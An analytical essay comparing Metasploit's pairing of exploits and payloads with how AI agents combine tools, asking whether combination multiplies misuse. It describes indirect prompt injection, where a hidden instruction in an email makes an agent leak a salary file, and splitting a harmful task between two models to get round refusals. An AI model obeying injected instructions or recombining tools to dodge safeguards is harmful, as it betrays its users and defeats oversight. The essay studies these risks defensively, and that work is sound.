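# Metasploit's interchangeable exploits and payloads as a guide to the misuse of combined AI tools

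## How Metasploit joins exploits to payloads, and how AI agents use tools

Metasploit is a free, open-source framework for writing, testing and running code that breaks into computers. Security professionals use it to test networks with the owners' permission, but criminals also use it to attack networks without permission. Users rarely have to write a whole attack themselves. They choose one piece of code that gets into a machine and another that runs once inside, and the framework joins the two. HD Moore, a security researcher, released the first version in 2003. Nearly ten years later, TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* found that security specialists still disagreed about whether it had made anyone safer. Moore argued that it gave defenders a way to measure their risk. Pete Lindstrom of the research firm Spire Security replied that it increased overall risk, because attackers can strike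 before most organisations have time to patch.

AI agents now work from interchangeable parts as well. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps, and a tool is a function that it can call, such as reading a file, searching the web or running code. Developers publish these tools in the thousands, and a user can connect many of them to one agent. Metasploit's history may help predict whether combining these tools will multiply misuse or whether each new tool will add only a small amount. Metasploit is an attractive precedent because it has been in use for more than twenty years, while the main standard for connecting agents to tools dates from late 2024. But its value as a precedent depends on how similar the two systems are, and they join their parts in quite different ways.

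### One attack, in two parts

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to gain access to a computer. A payload is the code that runs on that computer after the exploit succeeds. In its *Glossary*, Rapid7, the security company that now owns Metasploit, gives the common example of an exploit for a flaw in the Windows Server service, the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. Microsoft patched the flaw in 2008.

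In rough outline, an attack on an unpatched machine exploits a service that accepts requests from other computers but mishandles one kind, so that a malformed request overwrites part of the machine's memory. The exploit sends such a request, arranged so that the processor runs instructions the attacker supplied. The attacker can now run code on the machine but has not yet done anything useful with it. The code that runs next is the payload, which determines what the attacker can do. A simple payload opens a command line that the attacker can use remotely. Meterpreter, Metasploit's best-known payload, also lets the attacker copy files, collect the scrambled forms of users' passwords and reach other machines on the same network. A hired tester and a thief can use the same exploit, but the tester might stop at the command line, as proof that the flaw was real, while the thief would go on to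 the files.

Metasploit stores each of these parts as a module, a self-contained piece of code with a common interface. Exploits and payloads are two types of module. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework* lists others, including auxiliary modules, which do jobs such as scanning a network and carry no payload, and post-exploitation modules, which gather information or extend access on a machine the attacker already controls.

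Metasploit's *Developer's Guide* (2007) describes the fixed sequence in which the framework runs an exploit and a payload together. The framework first checks the settings of both modules. It then builds the payload to fit the limits that the exploit's author has declared, prepares to receive a connection from the target, and triggers the exploit. If the attack works, the user gets a session, which is a live channel for sending further commands to the target.

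### From eleven exploits to several thousand

Before Metasploit, researchers published exploits in whatever programming language they liked, each with a payload of their choice. According to O'Reilly's *Metasploit*, a chapter in a handbook of security tools, anyone who wanted a different payload had to edit the source code. Moore encountered this problem at a small consulting firm, on a team of penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems. *Metasploit and Money* (2010) lists the faults he found in nearly all the public exploit code he examined. Exploit writers hard-coded memory addresses, didn't say how much room the flaw allowed for a payload or which characters would break the attack, and included outdated payloads. To change such an exploit safely, a tester first had to rebuild the vulnerable system and try the exploit on it.

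He began the project as a game, with the target network as the map and the exploits as weapons. Version 1.0, written in Perl, came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits and was poorly received. One of its harshest critics became the second developer. Version 2.0 followed in April 2004 with a new module format, 19 exploits and 27 payloads. Perl then became an obstacle, mainly because it had weak support for Windows and for the style of programming that modules needed, so the team rewrote everything in Ruby and released version 3.0 in 2007. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 3.0 RELEASED!* lists 177 exploits, 104 payloads, 30 auxiliary modules, 17 encoders, which disguise or rewrite payloads, and 3 generators of filler instructions.

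Metasploit was a hobby for Moore and its other contributors until Rapid7 bought the project in October 2009. In Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising* (2009), Moore says development was held up because a few people handled almost every contribution, and nearly a year had passed without a stable release. Rapid7 then paid for full-time developers and a tester, and the framework stayed open source. A few months later, Moore wrote that the team had done more in three months than it would otherwise have done in a year.

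By July 2026 the framework held about 4,500 exploit, auxiliary and post-exploitation modules, and contributors had added 422 modules in the previous two years, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026). The nearest figure for 2007 is 207 exploit and auxiliary modules, so the total has grown roughly twentyfold. The comparison is loose because post-exploitation modules were not a separate type in 2007. The 2026 total also excludes payloads and includes exploits for flaws that vendors patched long ago.

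Filling that catalogue took extensive rewriting by Metasploit's core members as well as a common interface. Moore writes that in the early years they rewrote large parts of the modules outsiders sent in. They often rewrote a newcomer's first two or three modules completely, but left the newcomer the credit. Any comparison between Metasploit and a market in AI tools should take this work into account.

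### Why an exploit does not go with every payload

Metasploit's interface lets users combine exploits and payloads without rewriting code for each pair, but technical limits still prevent some pairs from working. The project's 2007 guide describes a check that returns only the payloads compatible with the chosen target, and Rapid7's *Working with Payloads* says that users can list the payloads a given exploit supports. People often describe Metasploit as a system in which any exploit works with any payload, and the 2007 guide encouraged this idea by saying that new payloads are "immediately usable to all exploits without modification". There are four main technical limits on pairing.

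A payload for Windows fails on a Linux machine because it relies on functions that Linux does not provide. A payload in native code runs only on the family of chips it was written for, because its instructions are specific to that family. If a flaw lets the attacker place only a small amount of code in memory, a large payload will not fit. A payload can also be damaged if it contains certain characters, because the vulnerable program may cut off or alter input that contains them. Many programs, for example, treat a zero as the end of a piece of text.

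Metasploit's current instructions for module writers still describe fields for all of this. The author of an exploit states the platform and the targets, and can state the space available for the payload and the characters it must avoid. The author can also rule out a type of connection. For example, a payload that has to connect back to the attacker is useless on a machine with no network access, whatever the machine's operating system.

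Some of these limits have exceptions or workarounds. A payload written in a language such as PHP doesn't have to match the target's processor, because a program on the target reads and runs it, as Metasploit's *How Payloads Work* explains. Payloads for 32-bit Windows also run on 64-bit Windows, which is why Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 12/19/2025* (2025) gives them as the new default on Windows. When space is short, Metasploit can split a payload in two. A small first part, the stager, opens a connection and fetches the larger second part, the stage. An encoder rewrites the payload to avoid forbidden characters and attaches a short decoder that restores it on the target. The decoder takes up space, so encoding can make the payload too large, and if a forbidden character remains after encoding, Metasploit stops with an error.

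Developers keep loosening the limits. Version 6.5 added an option for Linux targets in which the target reports its processor type and the framework supplies the matching payload, so the user no longer has to know or guess the type. Another change shortened the text that an exploit must carry, from 2,374 characters to 38 in Rapid7's example. The share of workable pairs is therefore larger than in 2007, but some pairs still don't work. Multiplying the number of exploits by the number of payloads counts nominal combinations, which are sets of parts that can be listed together whether or not they work or do anything new. Even a compatible pair fails if the target runs a version of the software without the flaw.

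### How an agent calls a tool

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or send an email by itself. To turn it into an agent, a developer puts a program around it and gives it a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description, and a specification of the tool's inputs. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to next week's meeting. The model reads the request and the list and writes a structured message that names the calendar tool and gives a range of dates. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text input. The model finds the meeting's time and city in the result and writes a second message, calling a timetable search tool. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the program stops it.

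Developers at first had to write a separate connector between each AI application and each outside service, so ten applications and twenty services could require two hundred connectors. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a common standard for these connections, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its main competitors later adopted. Each service runs an MCP server, a program that lists the service's tools in a set format and responds to calls to them. Ten applications and twenty services now need only thirty pieces of software, one each. Metasploit saved similar work for payload authors, who no longer had to adapt their code to every exploit.

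Agents can also load skills. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, and often code, for one kind of task, such as preparing a company's quarterly accounts. The agent typically starts with a one-line summary and loads the rest when a task seems to call for it. Unlike a tool, which performs an action, a skill guides the model through a task and can specify which tools to call and in what order. One skill may therefore describe a whole combination of tools that somebody else has already worked out.

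MCP makes the connections to tools interchangeable, because any application that follows the standard can call any server that does. The model handles the remaining differences between tools. If a user swaps one timetable service for another whose inputs have different names, the model reads the new description and adjusts its message, so no programmer has to write the adjustment.

### Declared types and interpreted text

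Metasploit's interface is typed, meaning that every module declares what kind of part it is and what it needs, and software can compare those declarations before anything runs. An exploit has one slot, which accepts only a payload. The framework also matches parts within a payload, automatically combining stagers and stages that follow the same convention for handing over the connection.

An agent's tools also have types, but these restrict combinations less than Metasploit's do. A tool's specification can require a date or an email address, and the program can reject a call that lacks one, but the specification does not normally state which tools may come before or after. The calendar tool does not refer to the timetable tool, so the model connects them by reading the output of the first and writing an input for the second. The model can use any number of tools in any order, and can repeat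 them. The possible sequences therefore have no natural limit, and counting them is an even poorer guide to useful combinations than counting exploit–payload pairs is in Metasploit.

The contrast should not be overdrawn. A real intrusion with Metasploit may involve many modules in succession, first to scan, then to break in, then to gather information. The 2007 release could even compare the results of vulnerability scanners with its own modules and launch attacks automatically. But that automation followed a matching rule, and beyond it a person had to plan the sequence, interpret what came back and decide what to try next. In an agent the model can do that work. (The two designs can also meet in one system, since Metasploit 6.5 includes an MCP server of its own.)

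Metasploit and AI agents also fail differently. Metasploit usually rules out an unsuitable payload before the attack, because the payload is not on the list or the framework cannot build it to fit. An agent can run an unsuitable sequence of tool calls to the end and produce a wrong answer or an action that nobody wanted. In practice, an agent is limited by the permissions of the accounts behind its tools, how much text the model can keep in view and how well it can plan. Another limit is that the model may recognise a harmful request and refuse it, whereas Metasploit runs any compatible pair that its user selects.

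### Deliberate misuse, hijacking and accident

Suppose a company's AI agent can search the company's files, read an employee's mailbox and send email, and a salary file ends up with someone outside. This could happen in three ways. The first is deliberate misuse, where the employee intends harm and tells the agent to find the file and send it out. The second is what security researchers call indirect prompt injection. An outsider hijacks the agent by sending the employee a message with hidden instructions, which the model follows when it reads the mailbox. The employee asked only for something innocent, perhaps a summary of the morning's email. The third is an accident, where the employee asks the agent to send a project folder to a client and the salary file is in it by mistake.

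All three cases may involve the same tools in the same order, but they call for different defences. A model that refuses harmful requests may stop the dishonest employee. Refusal helps less against hijacking, where the user's request is harmless and the danger comes from a tool's output. It matters more there that the agent treats tool output as information and never as orders. A pause for the employee to check the attachments would probably do more than either of these defences to prevent the accident.

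Metasploit's history bears mainly on deliberate misuse, since a person chooses the target, the exploit and the payload. It also has a counterpart to accidents, because an authorised tester can crash a server unintentionally, and module writers are expected to state whether an exploit might do so. It has hardly any counterpart to hijacking. An agent reads whatever its tools return and can take new orders from it, whereas an exploit does not take orders from documents on the machine it attacks. Experiments on agents often measure only one of these three risks. A high rate of successful hijacking shows that an outsider can turn a set of tools against the agent's user. It does not show how much more harm a person who already controls the agent could do with the same tools, which is the quantity for which Metasploit offers a precedent.

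## The case that interchangeable parts multiply misuse

The argument that interchangeable parts multiply misuse starts from the work that a common interface saves. Without a common interface, fitting N payloads to M exploits by hand takes up to M × N pieces of work, one for each pair. With one, each exploit and each payload has to be fitted only once, to the interface, so M + N pieces of work give users up to M × N pairs.

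Metasploit 3.0 had 177 exploits and 104 payloads in 2007, so its developers had 281 modules to write and maintain, which gave 18,408 nominal pairs. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of modules. Version 2.0, three years earlier, had 46 modules in total and 513 nominal pairs, so about six times as many modules gave 36 times as many pairs. Each further exploit added to version 3.0 created up to 104 new pairs.

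Many of those pairs could never work, but even if only one in ten had, 281 modules would have given about 1,840 working pairs, and the number of working pairs would still have grown faster than the number of modules. Developers can also raise the share that works. Version 3.0 included three exploits for flaws in wireless network drivers. These drivers run in the kernel, the protected core of Windows, where ordinary payloads don't work. Rapid7 explained that a special stager solved this by carrying the payload out of the kernel and into an ordinary program. This one new part let Metasploit's existing Windows payloads work with a new class of exploit.

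MCP's developers make a similar argument about connecting AI to other software. A year after announcing the standard, Anthropic wrote that connecting agents to tools and data had traditionally required "a custom integration for each pairing". Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) calls this the "M×N integration problem". MCP avoids it by needing only one server per service, and adoption has been fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of the software kits for building these connections at more than 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year, although automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly.

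However, M and N mean different things in Metasploit and MCP. In Metasploit, each compatible pair of exploit and payload is a possible attack. In MCP, M is the number of agents and N the number of services, so M times N is the number of connections that programmers no longer have to write. Connecting a calendar to ten different AI applications does not combine the calendar with anything else. The number that matters for misuse is how many combinations of tools are possible inside one agent, where the model combines them.

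MCP adds to that count indirectly by giving one model access to many tools. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that developers routinely gave agents access to hundreds or thousands of tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which draws on evidence from 177,000 MCP tools, points out that an agent can act on malicious instructions only if it has the tools to do so, and that some tools make crime easier. It also warns that AI coding agents can now build tools for other agents, so the supply no longer depends on human developers. Metasploit relied on human contributors, and its growth stalled when a few people had to handle almost every contribution.

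The number of tools is still a poor measure of danger. Those 177,000 tools would make about 31 billion ordered pairs, but each pair is not a separate kind of misuse. The count also depends on how developers package their software. Anthropic gives the example of a server from the internet company Cloudflare that covers about 2,500 operations with only two tools, one for searching and one for running code.

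### HD Moore's law

In 2011 Joshua Corman, then director of security intelligence at the internet company Akamai, stated the idea as a law. Rich (2013) quotes it in *Shattered Windows* as "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". Corman named it HD Moore's law after Metasploit's creator, punning on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

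Corman's law is about casual attackers. His slides, *Conventional Defenses + Unconventional Adversaries == ???* (2011), plot attackers' success against their targets' investment in security, with separate curves for casual attackers, for the hacking groups Anonymous and LulzSec, and for advanced attackers who persistently pursue a chosen target. People who rely on ready-made tools can do roughly what the tools can do, so they become more powerful whenever someone publishes a new module, even if they have learned nothing themselves. An advanced team that writes its own exploits gains much less. The law implies that the minimum standard for defenders keeps rising, because a level of security that keeps casual attackers out one year may fail the next.

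Rich explains that when someone publishes a new exploit, contributors quickly turn it into a Metasploit module, sometimes within hours, and every user can then launch the attack. He concludes that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch. He doesn't blame Metasploit alone, and he considers it an essential tool for security professionals. Criminals have their own toolkits and markets, and some sellers advertise exploits for flaws that vendors don't yet know about.

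This multiplies modules by users rather than exploits by payloads (M × N), since one expert writes an exploit and thousands of people can then use it. As Corman worded it, his law isn't about the number of exploit-payload pairs. It could hold even if every exploit worked with just one payload, provided that payload did most of what attackers wanted. Easy pairing still helps, because an exploit's author doesn't have to write a payload as well and users with different aims can share the same exploit.

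Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) extends the argument to AI. Breaking into computers once took skill. Then "script kiddies", a mocking name for people who run attack tools written by others, gained the ability without the skill, and the number of potential attackers rose. AI widens the gap, since current systems can carry out attacks with very little direction. The essay also raises a social concern, which is that people who get the ability from a tool skip the training that teaches professional ethics. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to bring down bridges, but they learn ethics during the long training that gives them this knowledge.

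An anonymous commenter on the essay objected that the number of unskilled attackers doesn't matter, because if they all use the same tools, a defence will stop either all of them or none. This is largely right for a single well-defended target. It is less convincing for the internet as a whole, where many machines remain unpatched and more attackers can reach more of them.

### Safe parts that are unsafe together

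A more careful version of the argument rests on harmful results that no part can produce alone, because counting pairs or users does not show whether a combination can do anything new. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave an early example in which the parts are AI models. An adversary splits a harmful task into pieces, then gives the hard but innocent-looking ones to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and the easy but plainly malicious ones to a weaker model that refuses less. Adversaries produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code and manipulative tweets at much higher rates with the two models together than with either one, because the task needed both ability and a lack of refusals, and neither model had both.

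Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, put the general idea into mathematical form. A capability is anything a system can do, such as searching a database or sending a message. An ordinary graph can use an arrow to show that one capability is enough to obtain another, but it cannot directly show that a result needs two capabilities at once. Spera therefore uses a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several capabilities together. Each arrow is a rule, S → T. An agent that has everything in the set S gains everything in the set T, and an agent that lacks any member of S gains nothing from the rule. In Spera's example of an agent booking a trip to Paris, finding the best price requires the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

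The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything an agent starting with A can eventually reach. To find it, one applies every rule whose requirements the set meets, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The Paris agent starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and retrieving the traveller's profile. After five rounds it has all twelve capabilities in the example. The last, a discounted package, becomes available only once the agent can book a flight, book a hotel and arrange insurance.

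Let F be a set of forbidden capabilities. A set A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F. Spera proves that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof is a single example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden. Its only rule is {u₁, u₂} → {f}. One agent has u₁ and another has u₂.

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}. The rule also needs u₂, so the agent with u₁ is safe.
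- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}. The rule also needs u₁, so the agent with u₂ is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}. The rule now applies, so the two agents together can reach f.

No smaller example would work. If every arrow started from a single capability, the problem could not arise, because anything the two agents reached together would trace back to one starting capability, and the agent that had it could have reached the result alone. A developer who checks each part separately, however thoroughly, therefore has no guarantee that the parts are safe when users combine them.

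The principle that parts can be safe alone but unsafe together is well supported. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied combined permissions for decades. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, cite an earlier theorem by McCullough, which shows that two systems may each prevent secret inputs from affecting what outsiders see, yet fail to do so once connected. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents can be provably safe alone and unsafe in a group, though they define danger differently, as running any program that behaves the same way as some dangerous program, known or unknown.

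When the rules are known, checking a particular set is easy. Spera gives an algorithm that computes the closure in time proportional to the size of the hypergraph, and the result can then be searched for forbidden capabilities. (Spera also states that it is computationally hard, specifically coNP-complete, to decide whether a set is minimally unsafe, meaning that removing any one member would make it safe. This appears to be a mistake, because running the same algorithm on the whole set, and then again with each member left out, answers the question quickly. The main theorem doesn't depend on this claim.) In practice, the difficulty is finding the rules, since nobody has a complete list of what thousands of tools can do together.

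### An exploit and a payload as a joint dependency

An exploit and a payload fit Spera's example closely. Let u₁ be an exploit that makes someone else's computer run supplied code, u₂ a payload that copies files, and f the theft of files from that computer. An attacker needs both to steal the files, because the exploit alone gets them in with nothing useful to run, and the payload alone is a program they can't start on the target. The theft is a joint dependency, a result that needs two or more capabilities at once and that none of them gives alone.

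The real rule also requires a third capability, access to a machine with the unpatched flaw. Other rules can lead to the same theft. For example, an attacker without an exploit might trick an employee into running the payload. In Spera's framework, a working exploit counts as "safe" only because it cannot reach f by itself. Few people would call it safe in the ordinary sense, and it may crash the target even when it carries no payload.

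The earlier salary file example works the same way. To leak the file to an outsider, an agent needs both a tool that reads the company's files and a tool that sends email. The theorem is more worrying for AI agents than for Metasploit because neither tool is a weapon and companies have good reasons to install both. A security team can keep exploits off its office computers, but it can hardly ban file access and email.

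Spera's framework also differs from the M × N count because its theorem concerns which results an agent can reach, regardless of how many ways there are to reach them. Adding a second payload that copies files over a different type of connection raises the number of nominal pairs, but if the first payload already worked, the closure gains no new kind of theft. The number of pairs is therefore weak evidence for or against the danger Spera describes, which can arise from just two tools.

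### How often joint dependencies occur

Spera also looked for joint dependencies in 900 trajectories, or sequences of tool use, from two public benchmarks and found at least one in 42.6% of them. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench G3, whose tasks use several online services, and 36.5% in TaskBench DAG, which breaks tasks into connected steps.

These figures are provisional. An automated rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the trajectories by hand and agreed well, but Spera accepts that the rule might still overcount or undercount dependencies. The same team processed both benchmarks, and planned repeats on two others were still pending. Both benchmarks also consist of tasks that need several tools, so the share is probably lower across everything people ask agents to do.

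Even an exact figure for joint dependencies would not measure danger, because an agent that needs both a flight search and a hotel search to price a trip has a harmless one. Spera says the data don't show that any safety incident occurred. The rate of "AND-violations" doesn't measure danger either, because these were planning errors in which a program started a step before it had everything the step required. One type of planning program committed them in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies.

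The 42.6% does support one premise of the argument, that tools often depend on one another in the way the theorem requires, as in the three-capability example. But the theorem proves only that safe parts can be unsafe together. Whether they often are depends on how many of the rules end in something harmful, which can only be found by measurement.

Wang and colleagues make this point about Spera's theorem and then attempt the measurement. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and kept the 651 that passed an individual safety check. Those skills form 211,575 pairs, and an automated scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs because their combined capabilities matched a forbidden pattern, such as reading files and sending data out. A person reviewed a sample with the help of two AI models and found that about 18% of the scanner's matches were real risks, weighted by how common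 each pattern was. With one further assumption, that comes to about 4% of all pairs, or several thousand that separate checks would miss. The estimate covers pairs that could cause harm, whether or not any have.

### Adding up the risk of many combinations

Even if each combination is very unlikely to cause harm, a large number of them might together make harm likely. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, the paper that introduced a set of tests called SCR-Bench, express this with a formula:

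R = 1 − (1 − r)^N

N is the number of possible paths, each a sequence of skills that an agent might use, and r is the average risk of a path. A path's risk is the probability that the agent follows it multiplied by the probability that it then ends in harm. If an agent follows a path in 2% of cases and 5% of those end in harm, the path's risk is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The chance that a path causes no harm is 1 − r. If the paths are independent and equally risky, the chance that none of them causes harm is (1 − r)^N, and the chance that at least one does is R = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

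The same formula applies to tools. An agent with 30 tools can use any of them first and any of the other 29 second, which gives 870 ordered pairs. If r is 0.001, the chance that none causes harm is 0.999 to the power of 870, or about 42%, so R is about 58%. R rises steeply with the number of tools and also depends heavily on r.

| Tools | Ordered pairs | R if r = 0.001 | R if r = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
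| 10 | 90 | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 870 | 58.1% | 8.3% |
| 60 | 3,540 | 97.1% | 29.8% |

Longer sequences make N much larger. Xie and colleagues note that the number of paths with k steps can grow roughly as the kth power of the number of skills. Thirty tools give 24,360 ordered sequences of three different tools. R would be practically 100% if r stayed at 0.001, but there is no reason to expect r to stay the same. A longer sequence has more points at which the agent can stop, choose something else or make a mistake, and most sequences of three arbitrary tools accomplish nothing.

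Nobody knows the average r for the tools people actually install, and the 0.001 is only an illustration. In Xie and colleagues' tests, harm averaged 33.6% with two skills together but 0% and 1.4% with each alone. Those results can't be used to estimate the average r, because the researchers chose the pairs to be dangerous in combination.

The assumption of independence is a more basic problem. Xie and colleagues describe the formula as "a risk-accounting approximation rather than an independence claim about real failures". In a real agent, the same model chooses every tool call and the same user's permissions apply to all of them. Suppose the model's safeguards block every harmful path in 999 sessions out of 1,000, but fail completely in the other session, so that every path leads to harm. Each path still has a risk of 0.001. But the harmful outcomes all fall in the same session, so the chance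 of any harm is 0.1%, compared with the 58% the formula gives.

Dependence can also raise the risk. If no two paths ever caused harm in the same session, their risks would add up to 870 × 0.001, or 87%. An average r of 0.001 across 870 pairs is therefore compatible with any overall risk from 0.1% to 87%, depending on how the failures are related.

If an organisation patches a flaw, a Metasploit exploit for that flaw stops working there with every payload. In version 3.0, that could remove up to 104 nominal exploit-payload pairs, the same pairs that publishing the exploit had added. Similarly, a rule against emailing outside addresses would disable every path in an agent that relies on sending such an email, whichever tool comes before that step.

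The formula also fits deliberate misuse less well than it fits accidents. It treats the choice of path as random, but a person who intends harm will choose the most promising one. If one pair of tools reliably does what that person wants, the other 869 add almost nothing. They matter more to someone who doesn't know which pair will work and is able to try many. An AI agent could make that search take much less effort, which is probably the best reason to think that having many combinations would help someone who intends harm.

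## Two cases against the prediction

There are two objections to the prediction that interchangeable AI tools will multiply misuse. The first is that counting Metasploit's combinations exaggerates what attackers gained, although Metasploit is still a valid precedent. The second is that the precedent doesn't apply, because a capable AI model can join tools together itself, without an interface like Metasploit's to do it.

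### Many pairs, few new abilities

Suppose an attacker has ten exploits and ten payloads, which make 100 pairs on paper. Forty of them fail because the parts are incompatible, leaving 60. The ten payloads produce only three distinct effects, A, B and C, because several do the same job over different kinds of connection. Ten exploits and three effects give at most 30 combinations that the victim would notice as different. The exploits probably overlap as well. If they open only four kinds of machine between them, the attacker can achieve at most 4 × 3 = 12 different combinations of machine and effect.

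| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Nominal pairs | 100 |
| Compatible pairs | 60 |
| Exploits × distinct effects | at most 30 |
| Kinds of machine × distinct effects | at most 12 |
| Distinct effects | 3 |

If the attacker could already produce effect A on all four kinds of machine, an eleventh payload that produces A adds as many as ten nominal pairs but no new result. An eleventh exploit that opens a fifth kind of machine adds as many as three results. Results still multiply, but as kinds of machine times effects, and both of those numbers grow more slowly than the catalogue. The spare pairs make the attacker more reliable without adding new results, because an attacker with alternatives can carry on if a vendor patches one flaw or security software starts detecting one payload.

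Real attackers seem to leave most of their alternatives unused. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this with a model of mass attackers, who go after large numbers of low-value machines. The number of machines open to such an attacker at time t is

N_V(t) = N × θ_V × e^(−λt)

N is the total number of machines, V the set of flaws the attacker exploits, θ_V the fraction of machines that have those flaws, and λ the rate at which owners patch them. If a fifth of a million machines run a flawed version of a program, and owners patch 90% of these in six months (λ is about 4.6 a year), the attacker can reach 200,000 machines at the start and 20,000 half a year later. A second exploit for the same version takes time and money to build, but it reaches the same 200,000 machines, so θ_V does not change. The attacker does better to wait until the old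 exploit is no longer profitable and then look for a flaw elsewhere.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams tested this on two million attack signatures, which are traces of real attacks recorded by the security company Symantec. As the model predicted, mass attackers mostly used one flaw per software version, preferred flaws that were easy to exploit, and were slow to adopt new ones. Earlier studies they cite found attacks on only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws.

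The data predate today's AI agents, and the model leaves out specialist groups that study a few valuable targets. The model also assumes that working exploits take considerable effort to develop. A framework that gives away finished exploits removes much of that effort, and an AI model that writes them might too. By the first model's logic, attackers would then add new exploits sooner, although a second way into the same machines would still gain them little.

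### Three meanings of multiplied capability

People who say that a common interface multiplies capability may mean that attackers can achieve new outcomes, that they can achieve old ones more easily, or that more people can achieve them. The redundancy argument concerns only new outcomes. Corman's law is about casual attackers, so it mostly concerns the number of people who can carry out attacks.

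Suppose 1,000 people each attempt ten intrusions a year and 5% succeed, for a total of 500 intrusions. If a new interface halves the work and everyone makes twice as many attempts, the total rises to 1,000. If it also brings in another 1,000 people who are just as active and successful, the total reaches 2,000, four times the original number, without anyone gaining a new kind of attack.

This arithmetic assumes that nothing else limits attackers. If criminals have the staff and money-laundering contacts to profit from only 600 intrusions a year, most of the other 1,400 are worth little to them. Several writers on cybercrime think this is closer to reality.

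### Targets, money and operational work

In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe disputes the assumption that more capability automatically leads to more attacks. If it did, he argues, chatbots, synthetic voices and deepfakes would already have caused widespread scams and misinformation, since they are nearly free and need no special skill. In his view, attackers have adopted them only gradually. Attackers want particular results and take the easiest route to them. Most can already get what they want by phishing, trying stolen passwords on other sites or exploiting well-known flaws, so a larger supply of exploits removes no obstacle for them.

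MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, reaches a similar conclusion from more than ten years of studying criminals' own systems. Criminals can buy malware, spam, phishing and access to company networks as services, usually for less than it would cost to build them with AI. After a break-in, the routes through a company's network vary so little that an ordinary script could probably automate them fully. Criminals mostly haven't written that script, because they succeed often enough by hand. The security company CrowdStrike reported that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. That time had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT's release, so MalwareTech sees little evidence that AI caused the fall.

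The broadest evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, in which Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime, and that beginners got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI coding assistants. The dull parts of the business, including administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen goods into cash, are a major barrier to growth. Criminal groups also compete for the same infected machines and customers, so a better tool may help one group take them from another without adding many victims.

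The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly, but they do not extend that argument to attackers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. They think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. However, they hold that physical and practical obstacles can limit misuse. A biological attack, for instance, still requires materials, specialised equipment and hands-on experience, even if AI supplies the information.

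Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that combinations matter. Their example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is a phishing campaign in which an attacker uses AI to scan social media profiles, choose employees to target and write each of them a personal message. Any of these tasks could be innocent. The harm comes from combining them, and a model asked only for a persuasive email has no information about the other tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong in email filters, browsers and operating systems. Their argument is about where to stop harmful combinations, and it doesn't support the idea that combinations are rarely harmful.

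### Cheaper and wider access

Defenders of the prediction can accept that most pairs are redundant and still argue that easier and wider access itself multiplies misuse. The analyst Mike Rothman told TechTarget that anybody could download and use Metasploit, and that it had made successful attacks easier for a lot of bad people. David Litchfield, another security specialist, argued in the same article that without such tools attackers would write their own. That is plausible for skilled attackers, but it cannot be true of the people Corman's law describes, who don't know how to write an exploit.

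The history that Hughes and colleagues describe supports the reply. As criminals standardised their tools and began to rent them out as services, some kinds of cybercrime came to need only a few badly paid workers with almost no technical skill. Ready-made parts had widened access long before AI arrived. This may explain why AI has added so little, since a beginner who already has a working script gains less from an assistant that can write one. If so, the same evidence makes Metasploit a better example of wider access, but it also gives us less reason to expect a second jump of the same kind.

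A reader of Saxe's essay challenged his claim that no flood of fraud had come. Losses reported to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. The rise began before ChatGPT existed, and the figures don't show how much of it is due to AI. But they make it harder to argue that cheap new tools cannot have mattered because little has changed.

The limits on attackers may not last either. Hughes and colleagues found the most disruptive uses of AI in logistics and automation, such as running many fake accounts and writing the opening messages of a fraud. An agent's ordinary tools for messaging, record-keeping and customer support are made for this sort of work, so they could loosen a constraint that more exploits would not. Krebs on Security (2026) already describes AI assistants as helping low-skilled hackers quickly automate attacks around the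 world. The forum study appeared in March 2026, and models have improved greatly since then, so its finding about beginners may not hold for long.

The redundancy argument shows that the number of pairs is not a good measure of danger. It does not settle how much harm comes from lower costs and more attackers. That depends on how tightly targets, money and labour constrain the attackers.

### The model as the connector

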